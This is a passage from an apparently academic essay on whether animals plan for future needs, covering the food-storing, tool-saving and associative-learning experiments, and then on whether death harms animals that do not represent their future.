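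Millikan's explanation also raises the question of whether factual thought needs language. In 2014 she linked the two, speculating that negation entered human thought as language developed. But she disagreed with Donald Davidson, who held that people can confirm they are recognising the same thing again only by agreeing with others who speak the same language. She thought a person's own measurements could confirm one another. By 2025 she was suggesting that perhaps thought had introduced facts before language did.

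Springle finds it unclear what makes human language special on this view. If the answer is negation, that repeats the claim about the form of human thought without connecting it to what people do with language. If the answer is an interest in dead facts, those facts are useful in human inquiry and so not really dead. She proposes that language and factual thought developed together, as part of social practices such as asking for reasons and correcting one another, so neither had to come first.

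In her reply, Millikan says she no longer knows of any argument that language must come before factual thought or arrive along with it, though language is clearly an enormous help. She adds that the connections among a person's unicepts depend on that person and not on their language. She does not answer the point about exploration. Springle's remark about inquiry seems to me right about the word "dead", but it barely weakens the underlying contrast, since inquiry is one of the activities Millikan thinks other animals lack. A bigger gap is the origin of negation. If thought came before language, someone must have been able to think that something was not so before anyone could say it, and Millikan does not explain how.

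### Reasons that work in one place

Hurley locates the difference between people and animals in how widely they can apply what they know. Animals, in her view, can act for reasons of their own, because they can try different means to one end and use one means for different ends. But they may be able to do this only in certain contexts, which she calls "islands of practical rationality". A monkey might work out that A outranks C from seeing that A outranks B and B outranks C, and still be unable to make the same inference about which tree has the most fruit. (This is an imagined case.)

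Her main real example is Sheba, a chimpanzee studied by Sarah Boysen. When Sheba pointed to one of two dishes of sweets, another chimpanzee got the sweets in that dish and Sheba got the rest. She kept pointing to the dish with more sweets, so she got fewer. When Boysen replaced the sweets with numerals, which Sheba already understood, Sheba immediately began choosing the smaller number. When Boysen brought back the sweets, Sheba again pointed to the dish with more.

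Hurley suggests that the numerals made a reason available to Sheba that she couldn't use when she saw the sweets. Alternatively, Sheba may have known what to do all along but been unable to stop herself from pointing at food. Boysen later gave a group of chimpanzees a numeral in one dish and sweets in the other. If the difficulty were resisting food, this should have been especially hard, because only one dish contained anything to eat. Three chimpanzees did as well as they had with two numerals, while two did no better than chance. This slightly favours Hurley's explanation, though she leaves the question open.

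When Sheba could see the sweets, she behaved like an animal that can be misled by the affordances it perceives. When she chose between numerals instead, she pursued a larger share that she couldn't see, which fits Millikan's 2014 account of represented goals better than Millikan's 2025 description of mice. This does not show that Sheba collected facts for their own sake, since Boysen had trained her to use numerals. Hurley's account may also explain why dead facts are rare in animals. If an animal can use a piece of information in only one context, it has no way to keep that information for an unforeseen use.

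### Plans that persist

Millikan's account concerns what people can plan with. *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), by the philosopher Michael Bratman, examines what a plan does once someone has made it. Bratman asks why people form intentions for the future instead of deciding what to do when the time comes. One reason is that they may have too little time to think then. Another is that people need to coordinate their activities with one another and with their own later actions. In *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000), Bratman describes adult humans as more than purposive agents, because they form plans and policies and see themselves as carrying out projects over time.

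In his example, he intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. The plan is partial because he still has to work out how to get to the airport. An afternoon limousine would get him there, but it conflicts with his plan to meet an old friend. He therefore rules it out without weighing its merits and compares only a cab and a bus after the meeting. His plans have to be consistent with one another and with his beliefs, and he has to fill in the means in time to carry them out.

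People also have to avoid reopening their plans too readily. Suppose someone has decided to go to the theatre instead of a concert, and on arriving finds that the tickets cost more than expected. Reconsidering would take time and might upset other arrangements. Bratman argues that it can be reasonable to go in anyway, even if a fresh decision would have favoured the concert, as long as the benefit of switching wouldn't make up for that time and disruption. People rarely calculate this. They rely on habits of reconsidering or not, which Bratman judges by how well they serve a person in the long run.

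An animal could look ahead very well without having plans in this sense. A mouse might compare the results of several routes, take one step along the best, then discard those results and start again. It might start in the middle of a 10-metre passage, with oats at the left end and seeds at the right. Each food is worth 10 and every metre of walking subtracts 1, so both trips are worth 5. The mouse happens to go left. After a metre, the trip to the oats is worth 10 − 4 = 6 and the trip to the seeds 10 − 6 = 4. Then a draught carries the smell of the seeds, and the mouse raises its estimate of their value to 13. The trip to the seeds now seems worth 13 − 6 = 7, so the mouse turns round. By the time the draught drops, it has walked two metres and is back in the middle, where both trips are worth 5 again.

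A mouse that had settled on the oats would have kept going if the apparent gain of 1 was too small to justify reconsidering. The first mouse has no such commitment, so nothing it worked out a moment ago gives it a problem to solve or rules out an option. Conversely, a patient who adopts a doctor's schedule of exercises has a plan but may never have represented what each exercise will lead to.

*Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026), a conference abstract, uses reinforcement learning theory to challenge Bratman. It defines planning as using a model of the environment to simulate the outcomes of future decisions. On this definition, an intention can't come first and prompt a search for means, because an agent has to consider the means to find out what an end is worth. This is plausible for many decisions. The woman may decide whether she wants a snack partly by working out how much trouble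 it will be. But the mouse in the passage also fits the definition while walking back and forth, so the definition leaves out the persistence that Bratman set out to explain. The abstract's evidence also comes largely from multi-stage choice tasks, which people can sometimes solve with a successor representation rather than by planning.

Persistence alone would not show that an animal has a plan, since a fly can keep walking in one direction for hundreds of body lengths. Kaufmann (2015), in *Animal Mental Action*, discusses planning among chimpanzees and distinguishes intentions to act immediately from intentions to act later. Pfeiffer and Foster's rats come closer to having an intention than the fly does, because hippocampal cells often traced a path home before the rat set off. But the rat might have been ready to abandon that path at any moment. To test this, researchers could open a slightly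 better route when the rat was halfway home and see whether it kept to its original path. If it did, they would still have to rule out inertia, for instance by testing whether a rat that had settled on one errand would reject a convenient way of doing another because it conflicted with the first.

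## Providing for a need that is not felt now

The woman was hungry when she looked for a way into her locked kitchen. Suppose that after eating she finds the key, locks the kitchen again and hangs the key beside her bed. She no longer wants food, but she expects to want some tomorrow night. A mouse that has just eaten may also carry oats back to its nest, which will leave it better off tomorrow. But carrying food that it will need later does not alone show that the mouse represented tomorrow, or the hunger it will feel then.

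### Hoarding and hibernation

A squirrel born in spring buries nuts in its first autumn. It has never lived through a winter, so it cannot have learned that food will run short. The ethologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt raised squirrels in isolation, on liquid food, in cages with nothing to dig in. When he first gave them nuts, they scratched at the bare floor and made the movements of covering a nut with earth.

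Fattening for hibernation requires even less of the animal. Ground squirrels fatten in summer and live off the fat while they hibernate. Eric Pengelley and Kenneth Fisher kept some in a room where the temperature and day length never changed, and the squirrels still fattened and hibernated about once a year. An internal clock makes them eat more in the right season. Their ancestors survived because the fat sustained them months later, but a squirrel doesn't need to have that benefit in mind to fatten.

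An inherited urge to store food does not explain how an animal decides what to store where. In *Animals Represent the Past and the Future*, Zentall (2013) describes an experiment in which researchers took some Carolina chickadees' stored seeds. These birds went on storing seeds, at a higher rate than birds that kept theirs. This looks like a blind urge, though storing more could also be a sensible response to theft. Scrub-jays avoid places where their stores have disappeared before. If another jay watched them store food, they often move it after the watcher leaves, but only if they have stolen from other jays. So whatever gives jays the urge to store food, they can learn a great deal about storing it.

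### The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis

The psychologist Doris Bischof-Köhler proposed in 1985 that nonhuman animals cannot anticipate and act to meet a need they do not have now. Thom and Clayton (2015), in *Route-planning and the comparative study of future-thinking*, call refuting this hypothesis the gold standard in research on animal planning. The reason is that a hungry rat will press a lever for delayed food, but perhaps only because it is hungry now. If an animal provides for thirst when it isn't thirsty, present thirst cannot be the explanation.

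Zentall's example of a person providing for a need not felt now is someone who packs swimming trunks for a beach holiday while it is cold at home. The psychologist Endel Tulving based a similar test on a story about a girl who dreams of a party with chocolate pudding. She gets none because she has not brought a spoon, so the next night she takes one to bed. To pass the "spoon test", an animal has to obtain a tool in one place for later use in another. But the girl may want pudding as much at bedtime as she will at the party, so saving a tool can show that an animal anticipates a future situation without showing that it anticipates a future need.

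Some animals seem to ignore even needs they will have later the same day. Monkeys that get biscuits once a day often throw the leftovers out of their cages, although they will be hungry again before the next delivery. Rhesus monkeys preferred two slices of apple to one but had no preference between eight and four, perhaps because four were enough for the moment. Chimpanzees, however, reliably chose eight pieces of food over six.

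In another experiment, two squirrel monkeys normally preferred four peanuts to two. The experimenter then changed the procedure so that whenever a monkey took two, he returned fifteen minutes later with eight more, for a total of ten. Both monkeys came to prefer the two peanuts. The experiment did not test Bischof-Köhler's hypothesis, because the monkeys already wanted peanuts when they chose.

People do not always provide for needs they do not feel now, either. *"These pretzels are making me thirsty" so I'll have water tomorrow* (2021) discusses how a strong present state such as thirst interferes with people's predictions of what they will want. An animal that fails a test while very hungry may have the same difficulty, so its failure does not prove that it could never represent a future need.

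Passing the test rules out present need as an explanation, but not past learning. A mouse might store oats in a shed because it once got hungry there and found some it had dropped, in which case it is repeating something that worked.

### Updating the present and reasoning about time

*On Being Stuck in Time* (Hoerl, 2008) starts from an argument by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett about a dog that digs up a bone it buried earlier. The dog may have formed a belief about where the bone was when it buried it, and kept that belief since. The burial caused the belief, but the dog doesn't have to represent the burial. This explanation is simpler than attributing two separate beliefs to the dog, that it buried a bone there and that buried bones stay put. The digging gives no reason to attribute both, since only their combination affects what the dog does.

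With the psychologist Teresa McCormack, Hoerl developed this idea into a distinction between temporal updating and temporal reasoning. An animal that only updates has a model of how things are. If a mouse discovers that the oats have moved from the stove to the table, it replaces "oats by the stove" with "oats on the table". The updated model doesn't represent the change, because it contains no record that the oats used to be somewhere else.

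The model can include things the mouse cannot currently perceive, and the mouse may learn about them from a single experience. The model can also represent some things as desirable and some places as good for certain activities. Hoerl and McCormack count this as a primitive way of representing goals. By acting on the model, the mouse can prepare for later events without representing them as later.

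Updating can make behaviour depend on how much time has passed. In a 1998 experiment, Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson taught scrub-jays that worms they had stored were still good after 4 hours but rotten after 124. Jays like worms better than peanuts. In the test, the birds stored one of the foods, waited 120 hours, stored the other, and searched 4 hours after that. They mostly searched for worms when the worms were 4 hours old, and for peanuts when the worms were 124 hours old.

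The jays might remember storing the worms five days ago and infer that they had rotted. Hoerl and McCormack suggest instead that storing the worms starts a timer. When the timer reaches a certain point, "edible worms here" drops out of the jay's model, and the jay searches for the peanuts, which are still in the model. The memory explanation also needs some kind of timer, since the bird would have to judge how long ago it stored the worms.

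Temporal reasoning requires a model with a time dimension. Such a model can represent different things at different times. Each time occurs only once, and the thinker can work out which came first. This matters when information arrives out of order. Suppose someone is told that the oats are on the table, and then reads in an older note that they are by the stove. She can ignore the note because it is out of date. A mind that only updates its model of the present would replace the newer information with the older.

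McCormack and Hoerl tested children for this limit in 2005. The children learned that a red button put a marble in the window of a box and a blue button put a toy car there, each replacing whatever was in the window before. They also learned that two dolls always took turns in the same order. Three-year-olds who watched the dolls press the buttons knew what was in the window, even though it was covered. When the dolls pressed the buttons behind a screen, the children could see afterwards only which doll was beside which button. They had to work out which button had been pressed last, and even four-year-olds found this hard.

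An animal that only updates its model of the world is present-bound, because the model contains no future events to choose between. Hoerl and McCormack think all nonhuman animals are like this.

### Objections to the updating account

The philosophers Gerardo Viera and Eric Margolis replied that animals perceive the order of sights and sounds, so they must represent at least some relations in time. This is a fair objection to the claim that animals represent nothing temporal, but perceiving that a flash came just before a bang falls far short of representing that tomorrow's hunger will follow today's meal.

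*Episodic memory in animals?* (Zentall, 2025) describes an experiment in which rats smelled between four and eleven odours in a row and learned to choose the third from the end. They could not know when the list would stop. Later they met a series of odours while looking for food in a maze, where they had no reason to expect a test, and all of them still picked the third from the end. Zentall thinks they replayed the list in memory. They might instead have kept the last three odours in order and moved each back a place when a new one arrived. That would be a kind of updating, but the rat's model would then contain an order of past events, which Hoerl and McCormack say an updating model lacks.

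Jonathan Redshaw, a psychologist, proposes a middle position, that animals may represent events without placing them at any time. Hoerl and McCormack object that it is unclear how such representations could guide action sensibly. But the sweeps of activity in a rat's hippocampus show one way they might, if the rat uses them to compare two arms of a maze. The rat would have to treat each sweep as showing what it would find if it went that way, without representing when the visit would happen. It would then be looking ahead, and so would not be present-bound.

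One might also suspect that the updating account can explain anything, because whenever an animal provides for tomorrow, one can say that it represents something as good to do today. The account does predict failures when information arrives out of order, but the best-known experiments on animal foresight do not test for them.

### Dates and thirst

Mariam Naqshbandi and William Roberts tested the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis in 2006 with squirrel monkeys and dates, which make monkeys thirsty. A monkey could take one piece of date or four. It got water after thirty minutes if it took one piece, but only after three hours if it took four. The monkeys were not thirsty when they chose, but they learned to take one piece.

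The monkeys learned this over 25 trials, so they may simply have come to avoid the larger portion because a long thirst had followed it. Zentall thinks associative learning would have difficulty bridging an interval of hours. But the first bad effect came before three hours had passed, because monkeys that took four pieces were still without water after thirty minutes.

Better evidence would be a monkey that changed its choice the first time it learned that the water would be late, before the delay had made it thirsty. Rats failed a similar test, which might be expected because they seem to learn how much they want a drink when thirsty only by drinking it while thirsty. In 2009, Regina Paxton and Robert Hampton could not reproduce the original monkey result in rhesus monkeys. The two species may differ, but the original finding has little other support.

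### Storing food where breakfast will be missing

Caroline Raby and colleagues designed their 2007 experiment so that scrub-jays could not learn from the results of storing food. On each of six mornings, they kept a jay in one of two compartments. One always provided breakfast, while the other had no food for the first two hours. The food was powdered, so the bird could not store it. On the sixth evening, the researchers unexpectedly gave the bird whole food and let it store some in both compartments.

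According to *Time in mind*, a review from January 2026, the eight birds had already eaten enough when they stored an average of about 16.3 items in the compartment without breakfast and 5.4 in the other. In a second experiment, one compartment always provided peanuts in the morning and the other always provided dog kibble. The birds tended to store in each compartment the food they would not get there in the morning.

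The birds had never stored food in these compartments before, so they cannot have been repeating what had worked. Hunger in the compartment without breakfast might have made them more likely to store food there, but this would not explain the second experiment, in which both compartments had breakfast. The psychologist Sara Shettleworth suggested that jays tend to spread each kind of food evenly, storing it wherever they had found less of it. This could protect them from a thief that takes only one kind, and it would not require them to anticipate where they would wake up.

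Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021), in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future*, looked for a case in which spreading food evenly and planning breakfast would lead to different choices. Their jays visited three compartments in turn, one a day, while the food alternated between peanuts and macadamia nuts. One possible schedule is:

| Days | Compartment A | Compartment B | Compartment C |
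|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Peanuts | Macadamias | Peanuts |
| 4 to 6 | Macadamias | Peanuts | Macadamias |
| 7 to 9 | Peanuts | Macadamias | Peanuts |

A jay that had kept track of both cycles would expect to be in A with macadamias on day 10, so it should store peanuts there. But A had provided peanuts twice and macadamias once, so a jay that spread its food evenly should store macadamias there. In a second experiment, the researchers alternated food with no food.

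Nine jays took part in the first experiment and eight in the second. They stored food about equally in all three compartments, which matched neither prediction. This counts against both explanations for Eurasian jays, but less clearly against planning in scrub-jays, because Amodio's birds had to combine a three-day cycle with a two-day cycle, whereas Raby's only had to remember what each compartment was like in the morning. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* (2025) reports that Raby's result did not replicate in Canada jays either. They may differ from scrub-jays, but the scrub-jay result still rests on very few birds.

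### Storing food for a different appetite

A jay that has eaten its fill of peanuts still likes raisins, so experimenters can give a bird one appetite when it stores food and another when it recovers the food. In 2007, Sérgio Correia and colleagues fed scrub-jays one food, then let them store both that food and a second one. Before recovery, they fed one group the first food again and the other group the second food. The birds given the second food came to store more of the first, which they had just eaten their fill of but would want later.

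Lucy Cheke and Clayton published a more complicated version with Eurasian jays in 2012. One bird's schedule might be:

| Stage | Food given first | What the bird could do |
|---|---|---|
| First storing | Usual diet | Store peanuts and raisins in both trays |
| First recovery | Raisins | Take food from tray 1 |
| Second recovery | Peanuts | Take food from tray 2 |
| Second storing | Peanuts | Store peanuts and raisins in both trays |

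When the birds stored food for the second time, three of the four preferred to put peanuts in tray 1 and raisins in tray 2. They had just eaten peanuts, so they may have set aside their present appetite in favour of a future one.

Hoerl and McCormack think the birds had simply updated what they knew about the trays. When a bird full of raisins searched tray 1, it was pleased to find peanuts, so it learned that tray 1 was a good place for peanuts. It learned that tray 2 was a good place for raisins in the same way. The birds also had little reluctance to overcome when storing a food they had just eaten, because wanting to eat a food and wanting to store it are partly separate in jays. A bird that has just eaten peanuts stores fewer of them than usual, but it still stores some.

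Amodio and colleagues describe another way jays could learn from the results of storing food. A jay that finds a welcome food may remember having stored it, and so become more likely to store that food in that place again. The bird would need a good memory when it recovers the food, but it would not need to think ahead when it stores it. This account also fits Correia's experiment, since the birds had already recovered food once before their second chance to store some.

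An experimenter could exclude both explanations by telling a bird in some other way what it would eat before it next recovered its stored food. For instance, a coloured light might always come before a meal of raisins. If the bird saw the light just before storing food and stored more peanuts the first time this happened, it would not be repeating a choice that had worked. The experimenter would also have to check that the light did not make raisins less attractive straight away.

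### Apes and ravens that save tools

Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call taught bonobos and orangutans to use a tube to get a reward from one apparatus and a hook to get a reward from another. They then blocked the apparatus and let each ape choose among the right tool and three useless ones. The ape had to leave the room, and when it returned later it could get the reward if it had brought the right tool. Lind (2018) reports in *What can associative learning do for planning?* that the apes had 16 trials with the tube and a one-hour delay, 12 with the tube and a fourteen-hour delay, and 16 with the hook and a one-hour delay. They chose the right tool more often than the 25 percent expected by chance, though Zentall notes that they did not bring it back very reliably.

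Mulcahy and Call ran another experiment to test whether rewards had simply strengthened the habit of carrying a tool. This time, an ape that brought the hook back got the reward without using the hook. The apes brought it on only 2 of 16 trials. Mulcahy and Call took the contrast with their earlier results as evidence of planning. Lind replies that the connection between the hook and the reward was harder to learn when the ape never used the hook to get the reward.

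Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath gave ravens a similar test in 2017. The ravens learned to open a box by dropping in a stone, and to trade a bottle cap to a person for food. They also handled some useless objects for five minutes without reward. Later they chose between the useful object and three useless ones, 15 minutes or 17 hours before they could use it. They mostly chose the useful object, even in the first test. In some tests they could instead take a small piece of food at once, but they usually chose the stone or the cap.

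Neither experiment strictly tests the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, because the animals presumably wanted the reward when they chose the tool. The experiments might still show foresight about a situation. But on Hoerl and McCormack's account, a raven could choose the stone because it wants food and represents a box that exists now, nearby but out of sight, which contains food and opens with a stone. The raven would not need to represent anything about the next fifteen minutes.

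Another criticism of the raven study, from Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Thomas Suddendorf, was that the ravens might have chosen the stone because they had come to value it, since it had brought food in training and the other objects had not. Hampton also argued that familiar kinds of learning were enough to explain what the ravens and apes did. *Great apes can defer exchange* (2013) reports that chimpanzees and orangutans saved an object and later exchanged it for food, but acknowledges that they might have picked it only because they had received so many rewards with it.

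An experiment that Mathias and Helena Osvath published in 2008 is harder to explain this way. They showed apes food that was out of reach, and later let them choose among four tools the apes had never seen. The apes tended to choose the one that could get the food. They had not learned to value that tool through reward, although it may have resembled tools that had worked.

### How a stone acquires value

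Lind tested the learning explanation by simulating both experiments. His model, taken from *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* (2016), learns sequences one link at a time. For a raven, the sequence is seeing the stone, taking it, reaching the box, dropping the stone in, and getting food.

The model stores two kinds of number. One, v, is how strongly a situation favours a certain action, such as taking the stone when it is there. The other, w, is the value a situation has acquired because of what usually follows it. Food also has an inborn value, u. Each time an action leads to a new situation, the model changes the number for that action:

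new v = old v + α × (u + w − old v),

where u and w are the inborn and acquired values of the new situation, and α is the learning rate. It changes the acquired value of the situation the animal has just left by the same rule:

new w = old w + α × (u + w of the new situation − old w).

Lind set α to 0.2, the value of the food to 6, and every v to 1 at the start. Suppose the box begins with no acquired value. On the first training trial, taking the stone leads to a worthless box, so its v falls from 1 to 0.8. But then the box leads to food, and its w rises to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. On the second trial, taking the stone leads to something worth 1.2, so its v begins to rise. The value of the food spreads back along the sequence:

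| Training trial | Acquired value of the box | Strength of taking the stone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 2.16 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 2.93 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 4.03 | 1.90 |
| 8 | 4.99 | 3.15 |

The ravens had at least eight training trials with the stone. Lind assumed that they had also learned five times that each useless object led to nothing, which reduces the strength of taking it to 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. The model chooses each action with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its v. If we leave out the small costs of acting and the option of doing nothing, the chance of choosing the stone over three useless objects is

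e^3.15 / (e^3.15 + 3e^0.33) ≈ 0.85.

So the simulated raven would choose correctly about 85 percent of the time on its first test, before it had received a reward in any test. It doesn't represent the box or a later visit to it while choosing.

The same calculation suggests why the apes did worse. Some had only five training trials with the hook, and they had no practice with the useless tools. The strength of taking the hook would be 1.90 and the strength of taking each useless tool would still be 1, which gives a 45 percent chance of choosing correctly.

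The model also explains how a raven could refuse a small piece of food. Lind gave the small piece a value of 2. The ravens had 35 training trials with the bottle cap, after which the strength of the response of taking it would be close to 6. A raven in the model would then prefer the cap by at least 50 to 1. It would not have to suppress an impulse to take the food, because the cap is the more attractive object, though an observer might call this self-control.

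All this depends on w. If the animal learned only from the inborn value of what came immediately next, taking the stone would never gain strength, because what comes next is a box, not food. After eight trials, the v for taking the stone would be 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, and the simulated raven would do slightly worse than chance.

Lind's simulations followed the main patterns in both experiments, although they underestimated how well the ravens did with the stone and overestimated how well the apes did in the experiment where they did not use the hook. He concludes that one cannot rule out associative learning, a weaker claim than saying that the animals learned this way. He had to guess some of the numbers, such as how much the ravens had learned about the useless objects. The model does not apply to the jays, because it does not include changing appetites.

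Lind's simulated raven represents even less than a present-bound animal does, since it doesn't represent a goal state and has only a high stored value for the stone. Hoerl and McCormack's raven represents the box and what is in it. A devaluation test could separate these explanations. If the food became unpleasant, the stone's stored value would stay the same, so Lind's raven would still choose the stone on the first test, while Hoerl and McCormack's raven would have no reason to.

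### Crows that choose the right tool for the box

Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, tried to design a test that a crow could not pass by choosing whichever tool it valued most. The team included Suddendorf and Taylor, two of the critics of the raven study. The crows learned that a stick gets meat out of a tube, a stone opens a platform box and a hook works a food dispenser, so every tool had already brought them food.

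In each trial, a crow looked for a minute at one apparatus containing food and then moved to the next compartment. Five minutes later, it could choose a stick, a stone, a hook, a ball or a small piece of apple. Ten minutes after that, it returned to the apparatus. The researchers taught the crows this sequence using only the tube apparatus, so the stick had brought food most often in this setting. When the tube contained only apple and the choice included meat, the crows learned to take the meat.

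The test used the platform box and the dispenser, which the crows had never encountered in this sequence. Nine crows began the training, and the four that reached the test scored 9, 7, 7 and 3 out of ten. A crow guessing among the five objects would get two right on average and would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting at least seven right. If it had learned to ignore the apple and the ball and guessed among the other three, that chance would be about 2 percent.

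A fixed value for each tool cannot explain this, because it would have led the crows to the stick. Rewards during the test would not have helped much either, since the stone was right on one trial and the hook on the next. A crow could have scored well by always avoiding the tool that had just worked, but the researchers found no sign that the crows improved during the test.

Seeing the platform box may have made the stone more attractive for the next five minutes. Boeckle and colleagues do not rule out some kind of associative learning, though they think it unlikely. They suggest testing this by destroying the box in front of the crow before it chooses. If the crow still took the stone, the box had probably made the stone attractive. If it took the apple, it would have used what it knew about the box.

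But that knowledge could be entirely about the present. A crow that only updates its model of the present would remove the box from it and no longer have any use for the stone. The proposed control would help show whether the crows think about something out of sight, but not whether they think about a future event.

Young children find this kind of task difficult. In an earlier study that Boeckle and colleagues describe, children saw a problem and then chose between two attractive objects, only one of which would solve it. Those under five chose at random, although they remembered the problem. The three successful crows did better, but they had much more training than the children.

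### Which results survive

Recent reviews still rely largely on the same experiments. In 2025 Zentall cited the jays, apes and ravens as evidence against the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, and the introduction to *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?* (2025) lists many of the same studies as evidence that animals prepare for the future. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* (2024) also counts the results of Correia and of Cheke and Clayton as clear evidence against the hypothesis, but adds that critics doubt whether these results show human-like foresight, and that some findings have failed to replicate.

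The crow experiment is the best evidence that an animal can choose a tool for a particular problem it cannot see. It does not show that an animal can provide for a future need, because the crows wanted meat throughout. Raby's scrub-jays are the best candidates for that ability. They had already eaten, and because they were storing food in those compartments for the first time, learning from earlier stores cannot explain where they put it. But nobody has shown that they expected to be hungry, and a tendency to spread food evenly would explain what they did, although Eurasian jays did not show this tendency.

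The remaining results show that animals can learn to provide for a need they do not feel at the time. If the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis is that animals cannot do this, it is probably false. The results do not refute a weaker version, that no animal represents a need as one it will have later.

A version of the children's button task might separate updating from temporal reasoning in crows. Suppose a crow learns that two keepers always visit the box next door in the same order. It also learns that a keeper with a red bucket replaces whatever is in the box with meat, and a keeper with a blue bucket replaces it with apple. The crow does not see the visits, but afterwards it sees both keepers with their buckets. To know what is in the box now, it has to work out which bucket came last. The test would need many different pairings of keepers and buckets, with no food until the end, so that the crow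 could not learn the answers one by one.

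## What can be good or bad for an animal that does not represent its future

Suppose a trap instantly kills a mouse that never represented its future. The mouse's death ruins no plans, so perhaps it loses very little. Judging what it loses first requires an account of what makes anything good or bad for an animal. Having goals may not be enough, because an animal might have goals and feel nothing.

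### Wanting without feeling

People can steer towards a goal without being aware of how they do it. *Bovine Prospection, the Mesocorticolimbic Pathways, and Neuroethics* (Comstock, 2019) gives two examples. A patient with blindsight, whose brain damage prevents conscious sight but leaves him able to respond to some of what is in front of him, can reach the end of a hallway by walking round an object he cannot consciously see. A distracted driver steers round a parked lorry and can't remember it afterwards. The patient is the better example, because the driver may have consciously seen the lorry and forgotten it at once. But only the patient's steering is unconscious, since he presumably knows that he wants to get to the end of the hallway.

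Neither case shows that a creature with no feelings at all could have goals, but the definition of a goal-state representation does not require feeling. A fly steers by comparing the direction it is facing with a goal direction, and an engineer could build a machine that did the same. Tests for goal representation do not measure feeling either. A rat may stop pressing a lever for pellets that once made it sick, but this does not show whether the thought of them disgusts it.

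An animal driven only by hunger and fear, with no representation of what it is trying to reach, might still feel hungry and afraid.

In *Consciousness, emotion and animal welfare*, Mendl and Paul (2004) say that most people's concern for animals assumes that animals are conscious, and argue that welfare scientists should investigate animal consciousness. They note that people process some things consciously and others unconsciously, which has led scientists to look for a similar difference in animals. Researchers use such experiments to study how an animal processes something, and devaluation tests to find out what its behaviour depends on.

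One could reply that feeling doesn't matter here, because an animal has an interest in whatever it wants. People often want things they will never experience. If a woman wants her brother to recover from an illness abroad, she gets what she wants when he recovers, even if she never hears about it. If that is good for her, satisfying a desire can apparently benefit someone without producing any feeling. A mud wasp that builds until its stem is 30 mm above the ground would then have an interest in the stem reaching that height, whether or not the wasp feels anything.

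The main objection is the philosopher Veit's view that only conscious creatures have welfare. A system that closes windows and draws curtains to keep a room at 20 °C has something like a goal, but few people would think that opening a window harms it. A defender of goal-based interests could require that the goals combine with one another and with new knowledge. But a computer program could meet that requirement too, and it is hard to see why the extra complexity should give it interests. The example of the brother gives the defender little support, because it is about a woman who has feelings and cares about him.

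Peter Singer, a utilitarian philosopher, combines the two ideas. According to Jones (2013), in *Science sentience and animal welfare*, Singer argued in 1975 that a being must be able to suffer to have interests. Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, says that conscious beings have an interest in satisfying their desires or in having pleasure and avoiding pain. On this view, only beings that can feel have interests, but those interests can include the satisfaction of their desires. The window system therefore has no interests, while the woman can still have an interest in her brother. This does not explain why a being's desires count only if it can feel, when it need not feel their fulfilment.

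The arguments about death concern animals that can feel, so from here on the mouse can too.

### Desires that death interrupts

Singer's argument developed from an old defence of eating meat. In 1896 the essayist Leslie Stephen wrote that nobody has a stronger interest in the demand for bacon than the pig, since without it there would be no pigs. On this view, killing one animal does no overall harm if another with an equally pleasant life takes its place. Singer points out that this would not justify factory farming, where the animals' lives seem more of a burden than a benefit to them. But he thinks some animals may be replaceable in this way.

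These are animals that are conscious but not self-conscious. They cannot think of themselves as existing over time, so they cannot want to go on living. Singer concludes that killing one instantly and painlessly goes against none of its preferences. If someone killed such an animal in its sleep and created another, then from the animals' own perspective this would be no different from the first one falling asleep and waking up. A person who dies in her sleep may have wanted to finish her studies, and creating somebody else does not make up for that. (Singer insists that a merely conscious animal's interest in avoiding pain still counts.)

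In a comment published with Singer's chapter, one reader objects that killing a cow on its way to better grass would frustrate its desire. Bradley makes much the same point in *Is Death Bad for a Cow?*, where a cannonball kills a cow heading for some grass. The cow only has to want the grass, not think "I will eat that grass later", and it cannot get the grass if it is dead. An animal can have a goal that lies in the future without representing it as future, so a trap that kills the mouse on its way to the oats prevents it from reaching a goal it already has. Singer's argument works better for a mouse asleep in its nest with a full stomach, which may remember where the oats are but may not be trying to reach anything.

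Other philosophers think only a special kind of desire makes death bad. Bernard Williams called a desire categorical if it does not depend on the person's being alive. Someone who is tired of life may want painkillers only if she is going to stay alive, and that desire gives her no reason to live longer. Christopher Belshaw holds that death is bad only for those who have categorical desires. Bradley answers that the cow's desire for grass is categorical, because the cow wants the grass unconditionally. If anything, conditional desires should be harder for a simple mind to have. Ruth Cigman sets a higher standard, requiring the individual to understand death as a radical and permanent change. Bradley objects that death would then not be bad for a baby.

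Bradley's own argument does not depend on what the animal wants when it dies:

1. Death is bad for someone exactly when it leaves them with less lifetime well-being than they would otherwise have had.
2. Death sometimes does this to a cow.
3. So death is sometimes bad for a cow.

Lifetime well-being is how good a whole life is for the one who lives it. McMahan (2015), in *The Comparative Badness for Animals of Suffering and Death*, reports that beef cattle can live for thirty years or more, but farmers usually have them killed at about three. On Bradley's account, a steer that would have been mostly content for the other 27 years loses that contentment, whether or not it ever thought about the next day. The same reasoning applies to the sleeping mouse, which would have wanted and enjoyed more oats after waking.

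Singer has a partial answer to this. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that if what matters is satisfying preferences, new people with new preferences could replace existing people too. Singer replied that creating a preference merely to satisfy it has no value. People don't make themselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water. If he is right, the desires a mouse would have formed tomorrow are no loss, because satisfying them would only have removed needs that its death prevents from arising.

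But this reply concerns preferences, not pleasure. Singer thinks a universe of happy sheep would be better than one with no feeling in it, so he accepts that an animal's future pleasure has value. He and Bradley disagree about whom it has value for. Singer thinks another animal's pleasure could replace it equally well, whereas Bradley thinks missing it is a loss to the animal that would have had it.

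### McMahan's discount for a distant self

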